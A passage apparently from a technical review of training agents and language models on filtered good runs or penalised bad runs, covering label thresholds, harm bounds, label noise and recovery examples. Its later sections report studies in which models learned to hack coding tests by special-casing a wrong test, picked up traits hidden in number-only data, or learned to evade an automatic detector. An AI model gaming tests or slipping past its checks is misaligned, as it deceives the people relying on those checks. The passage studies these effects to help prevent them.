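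Brandfonbrener and colleagues use two actions to show why the strict rule fails. One action always gives a return of 0.99. The other gives 1 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise. A starting policy that picks each action half the time has an average return of 0.5. A policy that imitates only the runs with a return of 1 always picks the second action, so its average return is 0.01.

Their main theorem limits how far the expected return can fall short of the return the operator asks for. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each of H steps, the shortfall is at most

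ε · (1/α + 2) · H²

where ε is the largest chance that a step turns out differently from usual, and α is the chance that the starting policy achieves the requested return. Take runs of 10 steps, in which one step in 1,000 has an unusual result. If half of the runs achieve the requested return, the shortfall is at most 0.4. If only one in 100 does, the limit is 10.2, which is no guarantee at all, because the highest possible return is 10. They prove essentially the same result for cloning the top share of runs.

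Many of the failures in this literature are failures to find the best policy, and a method can fail in this way while still improving on the starting policy. In another of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, the starting policy takes the better of two actions only 1% of the time. Imitating its successes raises this to 50%, which is still far from optimal but increases the expected return from about 0.02 to 0.5.

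### When copying successes cannot hurt

In reply to this work, Russo proves that exact cloning never makes good runs less common, even when outcomes are random. The route example is consistent with this result, because the share of runs that count as good under the strict rule rises from 45% to 90%. The clone does better by that rule, but the rule does not measure what the operator wanted.

He also gives a labelling method that cannot mislead in this way. The operator gives each run a value, rescales the values to lie between 0 and 1, and labels each run good with a probability equal to its rescaled value. The probability of a good label then equals the rescaled expected value, so raising one raises the other.

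Suppose the operator counts an accident as a loss of 60 points. A fast run is worth 10 without an accident and −50 with one, and a slow run is worth 5. Fast runs average 4. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the three outcomes are worth 1, 0 and 0.917, respectively. The next table compares the labelling rules after one round of cloning.

| Labelling rule | Takes the fast route | Accidents | Average value |
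|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 50% | 5.0% | 4.500 |
| Return of at least 8, no accident | 100% | 10.0% | 4.000 |
| Return of at least 4, no accident | 47.4% | 4.7% | 4.526 |
| Russo's random labels | 49.5% | 5.0% | 4.505 |

The random labels are safe but achieve almost nothing in one round, because the two routes are worth nearly the same and the labels hardly distinguish them. The lenient threshold gains almost six times as much. Russo's theory explains the difference with a formula that holds in every state:

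gain under a rule / gain under random labels = (spread under the rule / spread under random labels) × correlation

The spread measures how much the chance of a good label varies between actions (its standard deviation divided by its average). The correlation measures whether actions that tend to earn good labels are also the valuable ones. The formula gives 5.7 × 1 for the lenient threshold and 109 × (−1) for the strict one, so the strict threshold separates the routes very sharply but makes the less valuable route more likely to be labelled good.

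A moderately strict threshold can therefore beat faithful labels, as Russo shows with 100 options. One reliably gives a reward of about 0.9, while the other 99 average 0.5 but often give close to 0 or 1. At a threshold of 0.8, the reliable option passes 92% of the time and a typical volatile one 30%, so a clone picks the reliable option about three times as often as before cloning. At a threshold of 0.99, the reliable option passes 1.5% of the time and a typical volatile one 6.4%, so the clone picks the reliable option about a quarter as often as before cloning.

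Russo recommends the size of the policy change as a measure of improvement, but it measures improvement in the chance of a good label, so it cannot detect this problem. The strict rule in the route example produces by far the largest change in the table, and an operator who watched only this number would think that rule had worked best.

### Successes at a different task

Eysenbach and colleagues describe a way imitation can fail that does not depend on thresholds. They study methods that train one policy for many tasks and relabel each run with whatever it achieved. If a robot sets out for the station and ends up at the school, its run becomes an example of how to reach the school.

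Suppose the left road leads to the station 80% of the time and to the school 20% of the time, and the right road does the reverse. Customers order deliveries to the station nine times as often as to the school. The robot already takes the better road for each order, so it succeeds 80% of the time for both destinations.

More runs reach the school by the left road (18% of all runs) than by the right (8%), but only because the robot used the left road so much for other orders. A policy that copies the runs that ended at the school takes the left road 69% of the time, so its success rate for school orders falls from 80% to 38%.

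Eysenbach and colleagues call this an averaging step, because relabelling pools the behaviour for all tasks before picking out the successes. They prove that the resulting policy can be worse than the starting one, and that each repetition can make it worse. In a navigation test with two goals, one requested nine times as often as the other, the standard method failed to learn a near-optimal policy for the rarer goal.

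Their remedy is to divide the learned policy by the pooled behaviour and multiply by the original policy for the task. In the example, this restores the right road for school orders. On a standard set of goal-reaching tasks it made little difference, with a median improvement of 3%. The median improvement was 149% when they skewed the recorded actions and 62% when they skewed the goals.

The problem does not arise if there is only one goal and the robot pursued it in every run, as Hoang and colleagues' theory assumes. An operator whose logs mix several tasks should judge each run by the task the robot was meant to do, and compare it only with other runs of that task.

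### How much can harm that the labels ignore increase?

A labelling rule covers only the harms that its author thought of. Let h(τ) be some other harm, such as the number of flower beds the robot drives over, and let q be the share of the starting policy's runs that the rule keeps. The filtered distribution multiplies the probability of each kept run by 1/q, so

expected harm after filtering = (1/q) · Σ_kept P0(τ) h(τ) ≤ (1/q) · Σ_all P0(τ) h(τ) = (1/q) · expected harm before

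The inequality holds because h is never negative, so adding the deleted runs back cannot reduce the sum. If the rule keeps half of the runs (q = 0.5), the harm can at most double. If it keeps one in twenty (q = 0.05), the harm can grow by a factor of up to 20, for example from 1% of runs to 20%.

The rate of harm reaches this bound only if every harmful run passes the filter. If harm is unrelated to the label, filtering doesn't change its rate. The bound compounds over repeated rounds, so ten rounds that each keep half of the runs could multiply the rate by up to 1,024.

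The result comes from Jessica Taylor's work on quantilizers, systems that choose at random from the top share q of some set of actions instead of always choosing the best. According to *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the expected cost of choosing from the top 10% is at most ten times that of choosing from the whole set. Cloning the runs with the highest returns applies the same idea to trajectories.

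Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the bound applies to harm alone, not to harm minus unmeasured benefit. Suppose half of the runs do 100 units of good that nobody records, and the other half do 100 units of harm. The average effect is zero. If the filter keeps only the harmful half, the average becomes −100, even though multiplying the original average by 1/q still gives zero. Carey proves that when unrecorded benefits and harms can both be arbitrarily large, only copying all the recorded behaviour has a guarantee.

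Carey also tested the idea on three simulated tasks in which the score was a poor substitute for the real objective. In one, the score rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, while the real objective was to stay upright and travel far. Ordinary reinforcement learning got high scores but did badly at the real objective on all three tasks. Cloning the top-scoring human demonstrations did better on each.

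Cloning the top share was clearly better than cloning all the demonstrations only in the hopping task, and only when Carey kept the top 1%. It was somewhat worse in the other two tasks, driving a car up a hill and playing video pinball. The amount of data may explain part of this, since the top 1% is about 38 runs in the hopping task, 9 in the driving task and 4 in pinball.

### When the bound fails for a clone

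The 1/q bound holds for the kept runs. It also holds for a clone when a run consists of a single choice, as in the route example. There q is 0.45, so accidents could rise by a factor of at most 2.2, and they doubled. But when chance events occur during a run, a clone can exceed the bound by a wide margin.

Suppose the street is clear in 90% of runs, all of them good, and blocked in the other 10%. When the street is blocked, the robot waits 99 times out of 100, arrives late and gets a bad label. One time in 100, it cuts through a playground and arrives on time, and the reviewer labels the run good because they check only the clock and the traffic lights.

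The rule keeps 90.1% of all runs, so the rate of harm among the kept runs can rise by at most 11%. The starting policy crosses the playground in 0.1% of all runs and 0.11% of the kept runs. But every good run that met a blocked street went through the playground, so the clone crosses it whenever the street is blocked. This happens in 10% of the clone's runs, a hundred times as often as with the starting policy.

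This is because a clone copies the robot's actions but not its luck, a distinction Russo stresses. The robot rarely met a blocked street in the kept runs, but the clone meets one as often as the robot did across all runs. An operator who wants to limit ignored harm therefore has to check the share of runs the rule keeps in each situation, not only the overall share. The same applies to a language model, because it has no control over which prompts it receives. If reviewers accept only one in 100 answers to a difficult request, training on the accepted answers can make that kind of answer 100 times as common for that request, even if reviewers accept nearly all answers to other requests.

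### How many wrong labels can a method tolerate?

Reviewers also make mistakes about the things they do check. Let m be the chance that a reviewer passes a bad run, and f the chance that the reviewer rejects an acceptable one. If Q is the chance that an action leads to an acceptable run, the chance that it leads to a good label is

m + (1 − m − f) · Q

As long as m + f is below 1, this rises with Q, so the actions that earn more good labels are still the better ones. Random mistakes therefore weaken the lesson without reversing it. In Russo's formula the correlation stays at 1 and only the spread shrinks. If V is the share of acceptable runs from the current state, the share of the gain that survives is

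(1 − m − f) · V / (m + (1 − m − f) · V)

| Acceptable runs before training | Reviewer passes 20% of bad runs and rejects 10% of acceptable ones | Reviewer passes 50% of bad runs and rejects no acceptable ones | Reviewer passes no bad runs and rejects 30% of acceptable ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 76% of the gain | 47% | 100% |
| 50% | 64% | 33% | 100% |
| 10% | 26% | 9% | 100% |

Wrongly rejecting acceptable runs only shrinks the good set, which still has the right proportions. Accepting bad runs is more harmful, especially when acceptable runs are rare, because the bad runs can then outnumber the acceptable ones in the good set. A reviewer in doubt should therefore usually reject the run, provided that the doubtful runs are not all of one kind.

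These figures assume unlimited data and, more importantly, labelling mistakes that do not depend on how the robot behaved. Suppose the fast route now has an accident in 10% of runs and the slow route in 4%, and the robot takes each half of the time. Two reviewers each catch three out of every seven accidents. The first is equally likely to miss an accident on either route. A policy cloned from the runs this reviewer passes takes the fast route 49.3% of the time, which is slightly safer than the original 50%.

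The second reviewer catches every accident on the slow route, where people report them, but only one in five on the fast route. The reviewer passes 98% of the fast runs and 96% of the slow ones, so the clone takes the fast route 50.5% of the time. That share grows with further rounds, reaching almost 90% after 100.

A learned judge is likely to make mistakes of the second kind, because its errors depend on the content of what it judges. Abdolmaleki and colleagues' language model learned to exploit such errors in its reward model. A judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem, since the two reviewers in the example are equally accurate on accidents. The operator has to check a separate sample of verdicts for each kind of behaviour that training could make more common.

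## What do labels on whole trajectories miss?

A correct label can still mislead, because it applies to a whole trajectory while training changes individual steps. A delivery robot's bad run may contain 999 sound steps and one in which it crosses on red, but penalizing the run makes all 1,000 actions less likely. A good run may include habits that no reviewer checks, and a robot trained to imitate the run learns those too.

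### Finding the risky steps in a bad run

Multiple instance learning is a standard technique for learning about single items when only groups of items, called bags, have labels. A bag is positive if at least one item in it is positive. The obvious way to apply this to bad trajectories would be to treat each trajectory as a bag of steps, assume at least one step is risky, and infer which steps are.

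In SafeMIL, Burnwal and colleagues apply the idea to whole runs, looking for safe runs instead of risky steps. They fill each bag with K runs, either from the labelled bad set or from the unlabelled recordings. If a share α of the unlabelled runs is safe, an unlabelled bag contains at least one safe run with probability 1 − (1 − α)^K. With α = 0.05, that probability is 5% for a bag of one run and 99.9% for a bag of 128.

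SafeMIL and OSIL, a later method from the same group, both train a network to give each step a cost between 0 and 1, so that bad data score higher than unlabelled data. OSIL compares single runs, so it sometimes ranks one violation above another that is just as bad. SafeMIL compares groups of runs, called bags. It sums the costs of the steps in each run and averages these totals across the bag, which reduces the effect of such cases when bags are large.

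How do labels on bags of runs lead to costs for single steps? In very large bags, the difference between the two scores is proportional to

Σ (dB(s,a) − dU(s,a)) · c(s,a)

where dB and dU are the visitation distributions of the bad and the unlabelled runs, and c is the learned cost. The sum is largest when c is 1 for every pair that is more common in bad runs, and 0 for every pair that is less common there. (This calculation is not in the paper.) In the earlier SafeDICE example, crossing on red made up 20% of the steps in bad runs and 8% of those in the recordings as a whole, so its cost goes to 1. Waiting made up 10% and 22%, so its cost goes to 0. Ordinary driving made up 70% of both, so its cost doesn't affect the comparison and could end up anywhere.

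SafeMIL therefore penalises behaviour that occurs mainly in trajectories labelled bad, even if it is harmless. For example, if the robot drives fast on empty pavements mainly in runs where it also crosses on red, fast driving gets a cost of 1 as well.

Rare faults are also hard to find this way. To save computation, Burnwal and colleagues fill each bag with 128 short pieces of runs, five steps long in some tasks and ten in others. If a bad run has one faulty step in 1,000, a bag of five-step pieces contains 0.64 faulty steps on average. Raising the cost of that fault from 0 to 1 raises the bag's score by only 0.005. If a third of the steps were faulty, the same change would raise the score by 1.7, over 300 times as much.

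### How well SafeMIL worked

SafeMIL's second stage clones the unlabelled runs, giving less weight to those with a high learned cost. Burnwal and colleagues tested it on six simulated tasks, with 50 labelled bad runs and 200 unlabelled ones. The table gives each policy's cost minus that of a reference policy trained on the true rewards and costs, so a policy that scores zero is as safe as the reference.

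| Task | Cloning all unlabelled runs | Best rival with the same labels | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, speed limit | 14.7 | 6.9 | 1.2 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 89.8 | 60.4 | 10.2 |
| Ant, speed limit | 38.5 | 25.7 | 0.9 |
| Point circle | 83.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 |
| Point goal | 10.3 | 11.0 | 5.6 |
| Point button | −10.7 | −15.4 | −10.3 |

SafeMIL was the safest method on four tasks, and on the three speed-limit tasks its return was little or no lower than cloning's. On point button it was no safer than cloning. On point circle, a method that learns to rank unlabelled runs above bad ones was much safer than SafeMIL.

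Burnwal and colleagues summarise these results as a median performance 3.7 times better than that of the best competing method. This figure is hard to interpret because it comes from ratios of costs that are already differences from a reference, and on the point button task those differences are negative.

The data also suited the method. The bad runs came from the highest-cost quarter of the available recordings and the safe runs from the lowest-cost quarter, so none came from the middle half. The group later criticised SafeDICE for assuming this kind of division into two types.

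On two tasks, weighting each step by its own learned cost in the final cloning led to about the same safety and return as weighting whole runs.

Step-level information can be much more valuable when it is exact. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a program could judge a model's reasoning exactly. Over 150 updates, rewards based on those judgements raised the model's average score from 0.731 to 0.871 on cases it had not seen in training. With rewards for the outcome alone, 137 of the 150 updates had no training signal, and the score fell to 0.714.

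### Useful actions in an agent's failed runs

Some failed runs contain steps worth copying. *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning* (Lan, Bai and colleagues, 2025) studied language model agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. The main test was WebShop, a simulated shop with over a million Amazon products, in which an agent has to find and buy an item that fits a description.

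GPT-4, the expert, succeeded on only about 35% of the training tasks. Lan and colleagues trained a smaller model, Llama 3 8B, first on those successes and then on its own successful runs. It still failed about half of the tasks that GPT-4 had failed, in many cases because it bought something unsuitable from the first page of results. GPT-4 had often correctly turned to the next page, then failed for some other reason.

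Their method, EEF (for "exploring expert failures"), finds such useful actions by experiment:

1. Pick five evenly spaced states from one of the expert's runs.
2. Put the small model into each of these states, and into the starting state, and let it try to finish the task.
3. If the model fails from the start but succeeds from a later state, treat the expert's actions in between as useful. Train on them and on the model's own successful ending.
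4. If the model succeeds from one state but fails from the next, assume that the expert did something harmful in between. If it succeeds again from a later state, train on the actions that led out of trouble, but not on those that led into it.

Two methods from 2024 use failed runs without judging the individual actions in them. NAT trains on every run and marks the failed ones with a note in the prompt. ETO uses Direct Preference Optimization to make a whole successful run more likely relative to a whole failed one. Lan and colleagues object that both methods treat every action in a failed run as equally bad. The next table gives success rates in per cent. ScienceWorld is a set of simulated science tasks with longer runs.

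| Training | WebShop, 11,338 expert runs | WebShop, 2,835 expert runs | ScienceWorld, 2,120 expert runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning all expert runs | 37.2 | 39.6 | 53.0 |
| Cloning successful expert runs | 46.4 | 39.6 | 61.0 |
| NAT | 37.2 | 40.4 | 54.0 |
| ETO | 42.0 | 37.8 | 57.5 |
| Rejection fine-tuning, six attempts per task | 53.6 | 41.4 | 62.5 |
| EEF | 58.4 | 46.8 | 68.5 |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, because both methods gave the model six attempts per task in each round. EEF was ahead by five to six points in each case. Adding runs from GPT-3.5, a cheaper and weaker expert, raised EEF's WebShop results further, to 62.0% and 50.0%.

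EEF tries each state only once per round, so luck affects its results. Suppose the model succeeds half of the time from every state, whatever the expert did. In a quarter of cases, it will succeed from one state and fail from the next, and EEF will wrongly attribute the failure to the expert's actions in between. Such errors do limited damage, since every example that EEF trains on still ends in success. A more serious restriction is that someone must be able to restart the task from any recorded state, which is easy in a simulated shop but much harder on a real street.

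### Training on runs that never succeed

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, trained models to imitate entire failed runs rather than only the useful steps. The agents solve technical problems by typing commands into a terminal. Several stronger models served as teachers for Qwen3 students with 8 and 32 billion parameters. The scores are percentages on Terminal-Bench 2.0, averaged over three trials.

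| Training runs | Number of runs | 8B student | 32B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, successful | 8,100 | 5.6 | 15.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, successful | 8,100 | 10.5 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, successful and free of error messages | 1,700 | 7.9 | 19.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, failed | 2,500 | 3.5 | 16.1 |

The larger student learned slightly more from DeepSeek's 2,500 failures than from more than three times as many of Claude's successes. Because the teachers differ, this comparison doesn't show that failures are better training data than successes. With DeepSeek as the teacher, both students learned more from 1,700 clean successes than from the 2,500 failures, although the tasks were not the same. The 32B student still learned a great deal from runs that never solved the task, since it scored only about 3.5% before this training.

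Yang and colleagues think the trained model learned a way of working. DeepSeek tends to look at a file or folder before changing it, while Claude takes more direct routes. They found that 13.4% of actions in DeepSeek's successes followed a look at the relevant file or folder, compared with 14.1% in its failures and 2.5% in Claude's successes.

To test the idea, they removed some turns from the training signal in DeepSeek's successful runs. Removing the turns in which DeepSeek looked at something relevant to a later action lowered the 32B student's score from 20.6 to 17.2, while removing the same number of turns at random lowered it only to 19.1. The difference is modest but in the expected direction.

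The 8B student's 3.5% when trained on failed runs suggests that a small model may have difficulty learning a good procedure from a run that ended badly. The 32B student's results may therefore not hold for smaller models.

### A failure at one task can be a success at another

*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) relabels failed runs of language-model agents with new goals, using the kind of goal relabelling that Eysenbach and colleagues studied. For example, an agent asked to find a supplier under a certain price might compare seven and return one just above the limit. The run fails at that task but is a correct example of comparing seven suppliers.

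AgentHER first discards runs with serious reasoning errors and lists what each remaining run achieved. One language model then writes a request that the run would have satisfied, and a different model checks whether the run and request match. The method accepts the new example only if both models are confident. Of 3,000 failed runs on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, 2,144 passed. Human annotators judged 97.1% of a sample of the accepted examples valid.

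| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | Success on unseen WebArena tasks |
|---|---|
| Successful runs only | 17.8% |
| AgentHER without the confidence check | 22.3% |
| AgentHER with randomly chosen goals | 20.4% |
| AgentHER | 26.5% |

Gains over training on successes were similar for three other models and for a second benchmark that tests the use of software tools, ranging from 7.6 to 11.4 points. The row for randomly chosen goals is puzzling, because random goals should not beat training on successes alone if correct goals explain the whole gain. Some of the gain probably comes from something else, such as extra practice at operating websites.

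Ding also found that ETO beat training on successes alone in all eight comparisons, by two to four points, while Lan and colleagues found it worse in all three of theirs. Among many other differences in set-up, Lan and colleagues' version of ETO compared the model's own new runs with the expert's, while Ding's compared recorded successes and failures at the same task. Penalising whole failed runs can evidently help or hurt, depending on the set-up.

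Giving a trajectory a new goal can't make a safety violation acceptable. A delivery robot that crosses on red has behaved badly whatever address it was going to. A new goal can fix a missed price limit, which AgentHER calls a constraint violation, but not damage to other people.

### Correct answers with suspicious reasoning

Good runs raise the opposite problem, since they may contain something the label doesn't cover. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on only honest solutions, and this made it cheat more often.

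They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the visible test cases was wrong. A model can pass such a test only by adding a special case for it, which the team counted as a hack. The experiment had four steps:

1. Tell the model to pass the tests even if that takes special-casing. It then hacked 28% of the time.
2. Sample ten solutions to each problem and keep only honest ones. The team checked a large part of the 146 that remained by hand and removed two or three hacks that the automatic judge had missed.
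3. Train the model on these solutions, including the reasoning before each answer, but delete the instruction that encouraged hacking.
4. Test the model on new problems of the same kind.

The trained model hacked significantly more often than the original. When the team kept the instruction during training, the hack rate fell, as expected from training on honest examples.

The difference lies in the reasoning traces, half of which mentioned the test cases. The model stated an intention to pass the tests in 32% of traces and noted that a test was wrong in 20%. In one trace, it considered building a workaround for the incorrect test, then chose the correct logic. The label covered only the final code, so training also reinforced the reasoning about tests, now without the instruction that had prompted it.

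This is consistent with the theory of filtering, because only a perfect clone of honest solutions would be certain never to hack. No clone is perfect, and a model may pick up some parts of its examples faster than others. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the model hacks in 40% of cases when its reasoning dwells on the tests and in 5% of cases otherwise. If it dwells on the tests 10% of the time, its overall hack rate is 8.5%. If training on the traces raised that share to 32% and changed nothing else, the hack rate would rise to 16.2%.

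The same arithmetic explains why the result depends on the model. A model that already dwells on the tests 90% of the time hacks in 36.5% of cases, and training on the same traces would lower that rate to 16.2%. Azarbal and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. The hack rate rose for GPT-4o but fell for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which started with high rates. For every model, the rate was higher than when they kept the instruction in.

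The team confirmed the effect only on these coding problems and a multiple-choice version of them, and they think it is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack. Training on the answers without the reasoning would show more directly whether the reasoning causes the effect, but they had not done this. Azarbal has since worked on the reverse procedure, which generates answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour and trains on them under a more tolerant one.

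### Traits that survive filtering

In the coding experiment, a careful reader could have found the suspicious reasoning. Cloud and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a trait can also pass through data in which nobody would see it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models:

- A teacher model gets an instruction to love some animal, such as cats, and then continues lists of random three-digit numbers.
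- A filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
- A student model trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about the animal.
- The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal, in 50 different wordings.

In some cases the student names the teacher's animal far more often than before. The training answers contain only numbers, so no rule that judges their visible content could have removed the trait.

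Nief and colleagues then investigated when this happens. They trained the student with LoRA, a low-compute method that keeps a model's original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them. The correction's rank determines how complex it can be. In both training and testing, they used a system prompt, a short opening text that gives the model a name. The table shows the percentage of the time that Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves after training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. The untrained model's figure was 8.9 per cent.

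| System prompt in training | System prompt in the test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 22.0 |
| Qwen | None | 11.4 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 10.7 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 61.0 | 97.9 | 95.7 | 17.9 |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The effect peaks at a moderate rank and disappears when training changes all of the model's weights. It also largely disappears when the test prompt differs from the training prompt. The team found no effect in Llama 3.1, and none for dolphins at any rank. They also cite earlier work in which the effect disappeared when training skipped the numbers that teacher and student would have predicted differently.

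Nief and colleagues conclude that this is a fragile way to transmit a trait. That is true for someone trying to plant one, but the results are less reassuring for an operator who wants to rule one out. LoRA is common in practice, and Ding used it at rank 16 to train the open models in the AgentHER experiments. Because the trait depends on the prompt, a safety check can also miss it. A student trained under the ChatGPT prompt mentioned wolves 97.9% of the time under that prompt and 0.9% of the time under Qwen's. Operators should therefore run safety checks with the prompt the model will have in use.

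The LoRA explanation may not cover every case. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-class models, and OpenAI doesn't publish how its service fine-tunes them.

A hidden signal of this kind doesn't fully explain the coding result either. Azarbal and colleagues expected the signal to fail when the student is a different model from the one that wrote the data, but GPT-4o also hacked more after training on GPT-4o-mini's solutions. They say the signal may have contributed to the effect in GPT-4o-mini, which was the strongest.

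When an automatic detector assigns the labels, training can also teach a policy to evade the detector instead of behaving well. According to *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), even a complete record of the training can't show which passing answers are correct.

### Good runs do not show how to recover

A run without mistakes contains no example of recovering from one. This matters because a policy cloned from such runs makes small errors that take it into situations its examples never covered. Suppose a robot has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going off course at each step of a 1,000-step run. If it never gets back on course, it spends 37% of its steps off course on average. If it has a 10% chance of getting back at each step, that falls to about 1%.

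Strict labels make recovery examples scarcer among the good runs. If a single wheel on the carriageway makes a run bad, every run in which the robot strayed and steered back goes in the bad set. Training on bad examples then penalises the recovery along with the mistake. SIM's classifier would have the same problem, because steering back onto the pavement, like straying off it, is more common in the bad runs than elsewhere.

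The filtered distribution doesn't specify how a policy should act after a violation. Russo's rule for single actions divides one probability of a good run by another. Once a violation has made the run bad, both probabilities are zero, and the rule gives 0/0. This matters because no trained policy avoids violations entirely.

One standard remedy is to collect corrections in the states that the learner itself reaches. The robot drives under its current policy, and an expert gives the right action for each state along the way, including states the expert would never have reached. The policy then trains on the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats. The best-known version is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It needs an expert who is available throughout and new runs in which the robot makes mistakes, so it can't be used for purely offline training.

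### Examples that start badly and end well

The other standard remedy is to start the robot in a bad situation and demonstrate how to recover. An engineer can put the robot on the roadway of a closed street and record how a person steers it back, without waiting for it to stray there by itself.

When a run contains both a mistake and a recovery, what the policy learns depends on which part it copies. Suppose 20 out of 100 recorded runs take a wrong turn at a junction and then recover. A policy that clones all the runs whole learns to recover, but also to take the wrong turn 20% of the time. If it instead clones those 20 runs only from after the wrong turn, it learns the recovery without the mistake.

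EEF uses this remedy for language models. In one of Lan and colleagues' examples, GPT-3.5 has to buy a black wall lamp. It opens the page for a table lamp by mistake, notices, and goes back to the search. The small model could complete this task from the beginning but not from the table lamp's page, because it had not learned to go back. EEF would train it on the step back but not on the mistaken click. After training with EEF, the model was better at using "next page" and "back to search" than models trained with the other methods. The overall success rates don't separate the effect of these recoveries from that of the expert's other useful actions.

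Azarbal and colleagues trained a model on whole traces of honest solutions, without this precaution. Some of the traces started with a plan to get around a test and ended with correct code. The model's tendency to hack went up after training.

Training on examples with more recoveries doesn't necessarily produce a better student. Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek attempt 1,100 hard terminal tasks five times each, then compared the shortest and longest successful runs on each task. The longest runs averaged 3.8 turns with errors, compared with 2.7 for the shortest, so they presumably contained more recoveries. Students trained on the longest runs scored slightly lower than those trained on the shortest, at 12.7% compared with 13.9% for the 32B model and 5.2% compared with 6.0% for the 8B model.

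Yang and colleagues also removed every run in which the terminal had shown an error message. This cut each teacher's data from 8,100 runs to 1,700, yet the 32B student trained on DeepSeek's runs lost only 1.5 points. Students of the other three teachers lost four to six. Visible errors and recoveries therefore don't explain why DeepSeek was the best teacher.

These results don't rule out a benefit from recovery examples. A longer run contains more mistakes as well as more recoveries, and a student that clones the whole run learns both. Comparing students trained on the same long runs, with and without the mistaken actions, would show whether the recoveries help.
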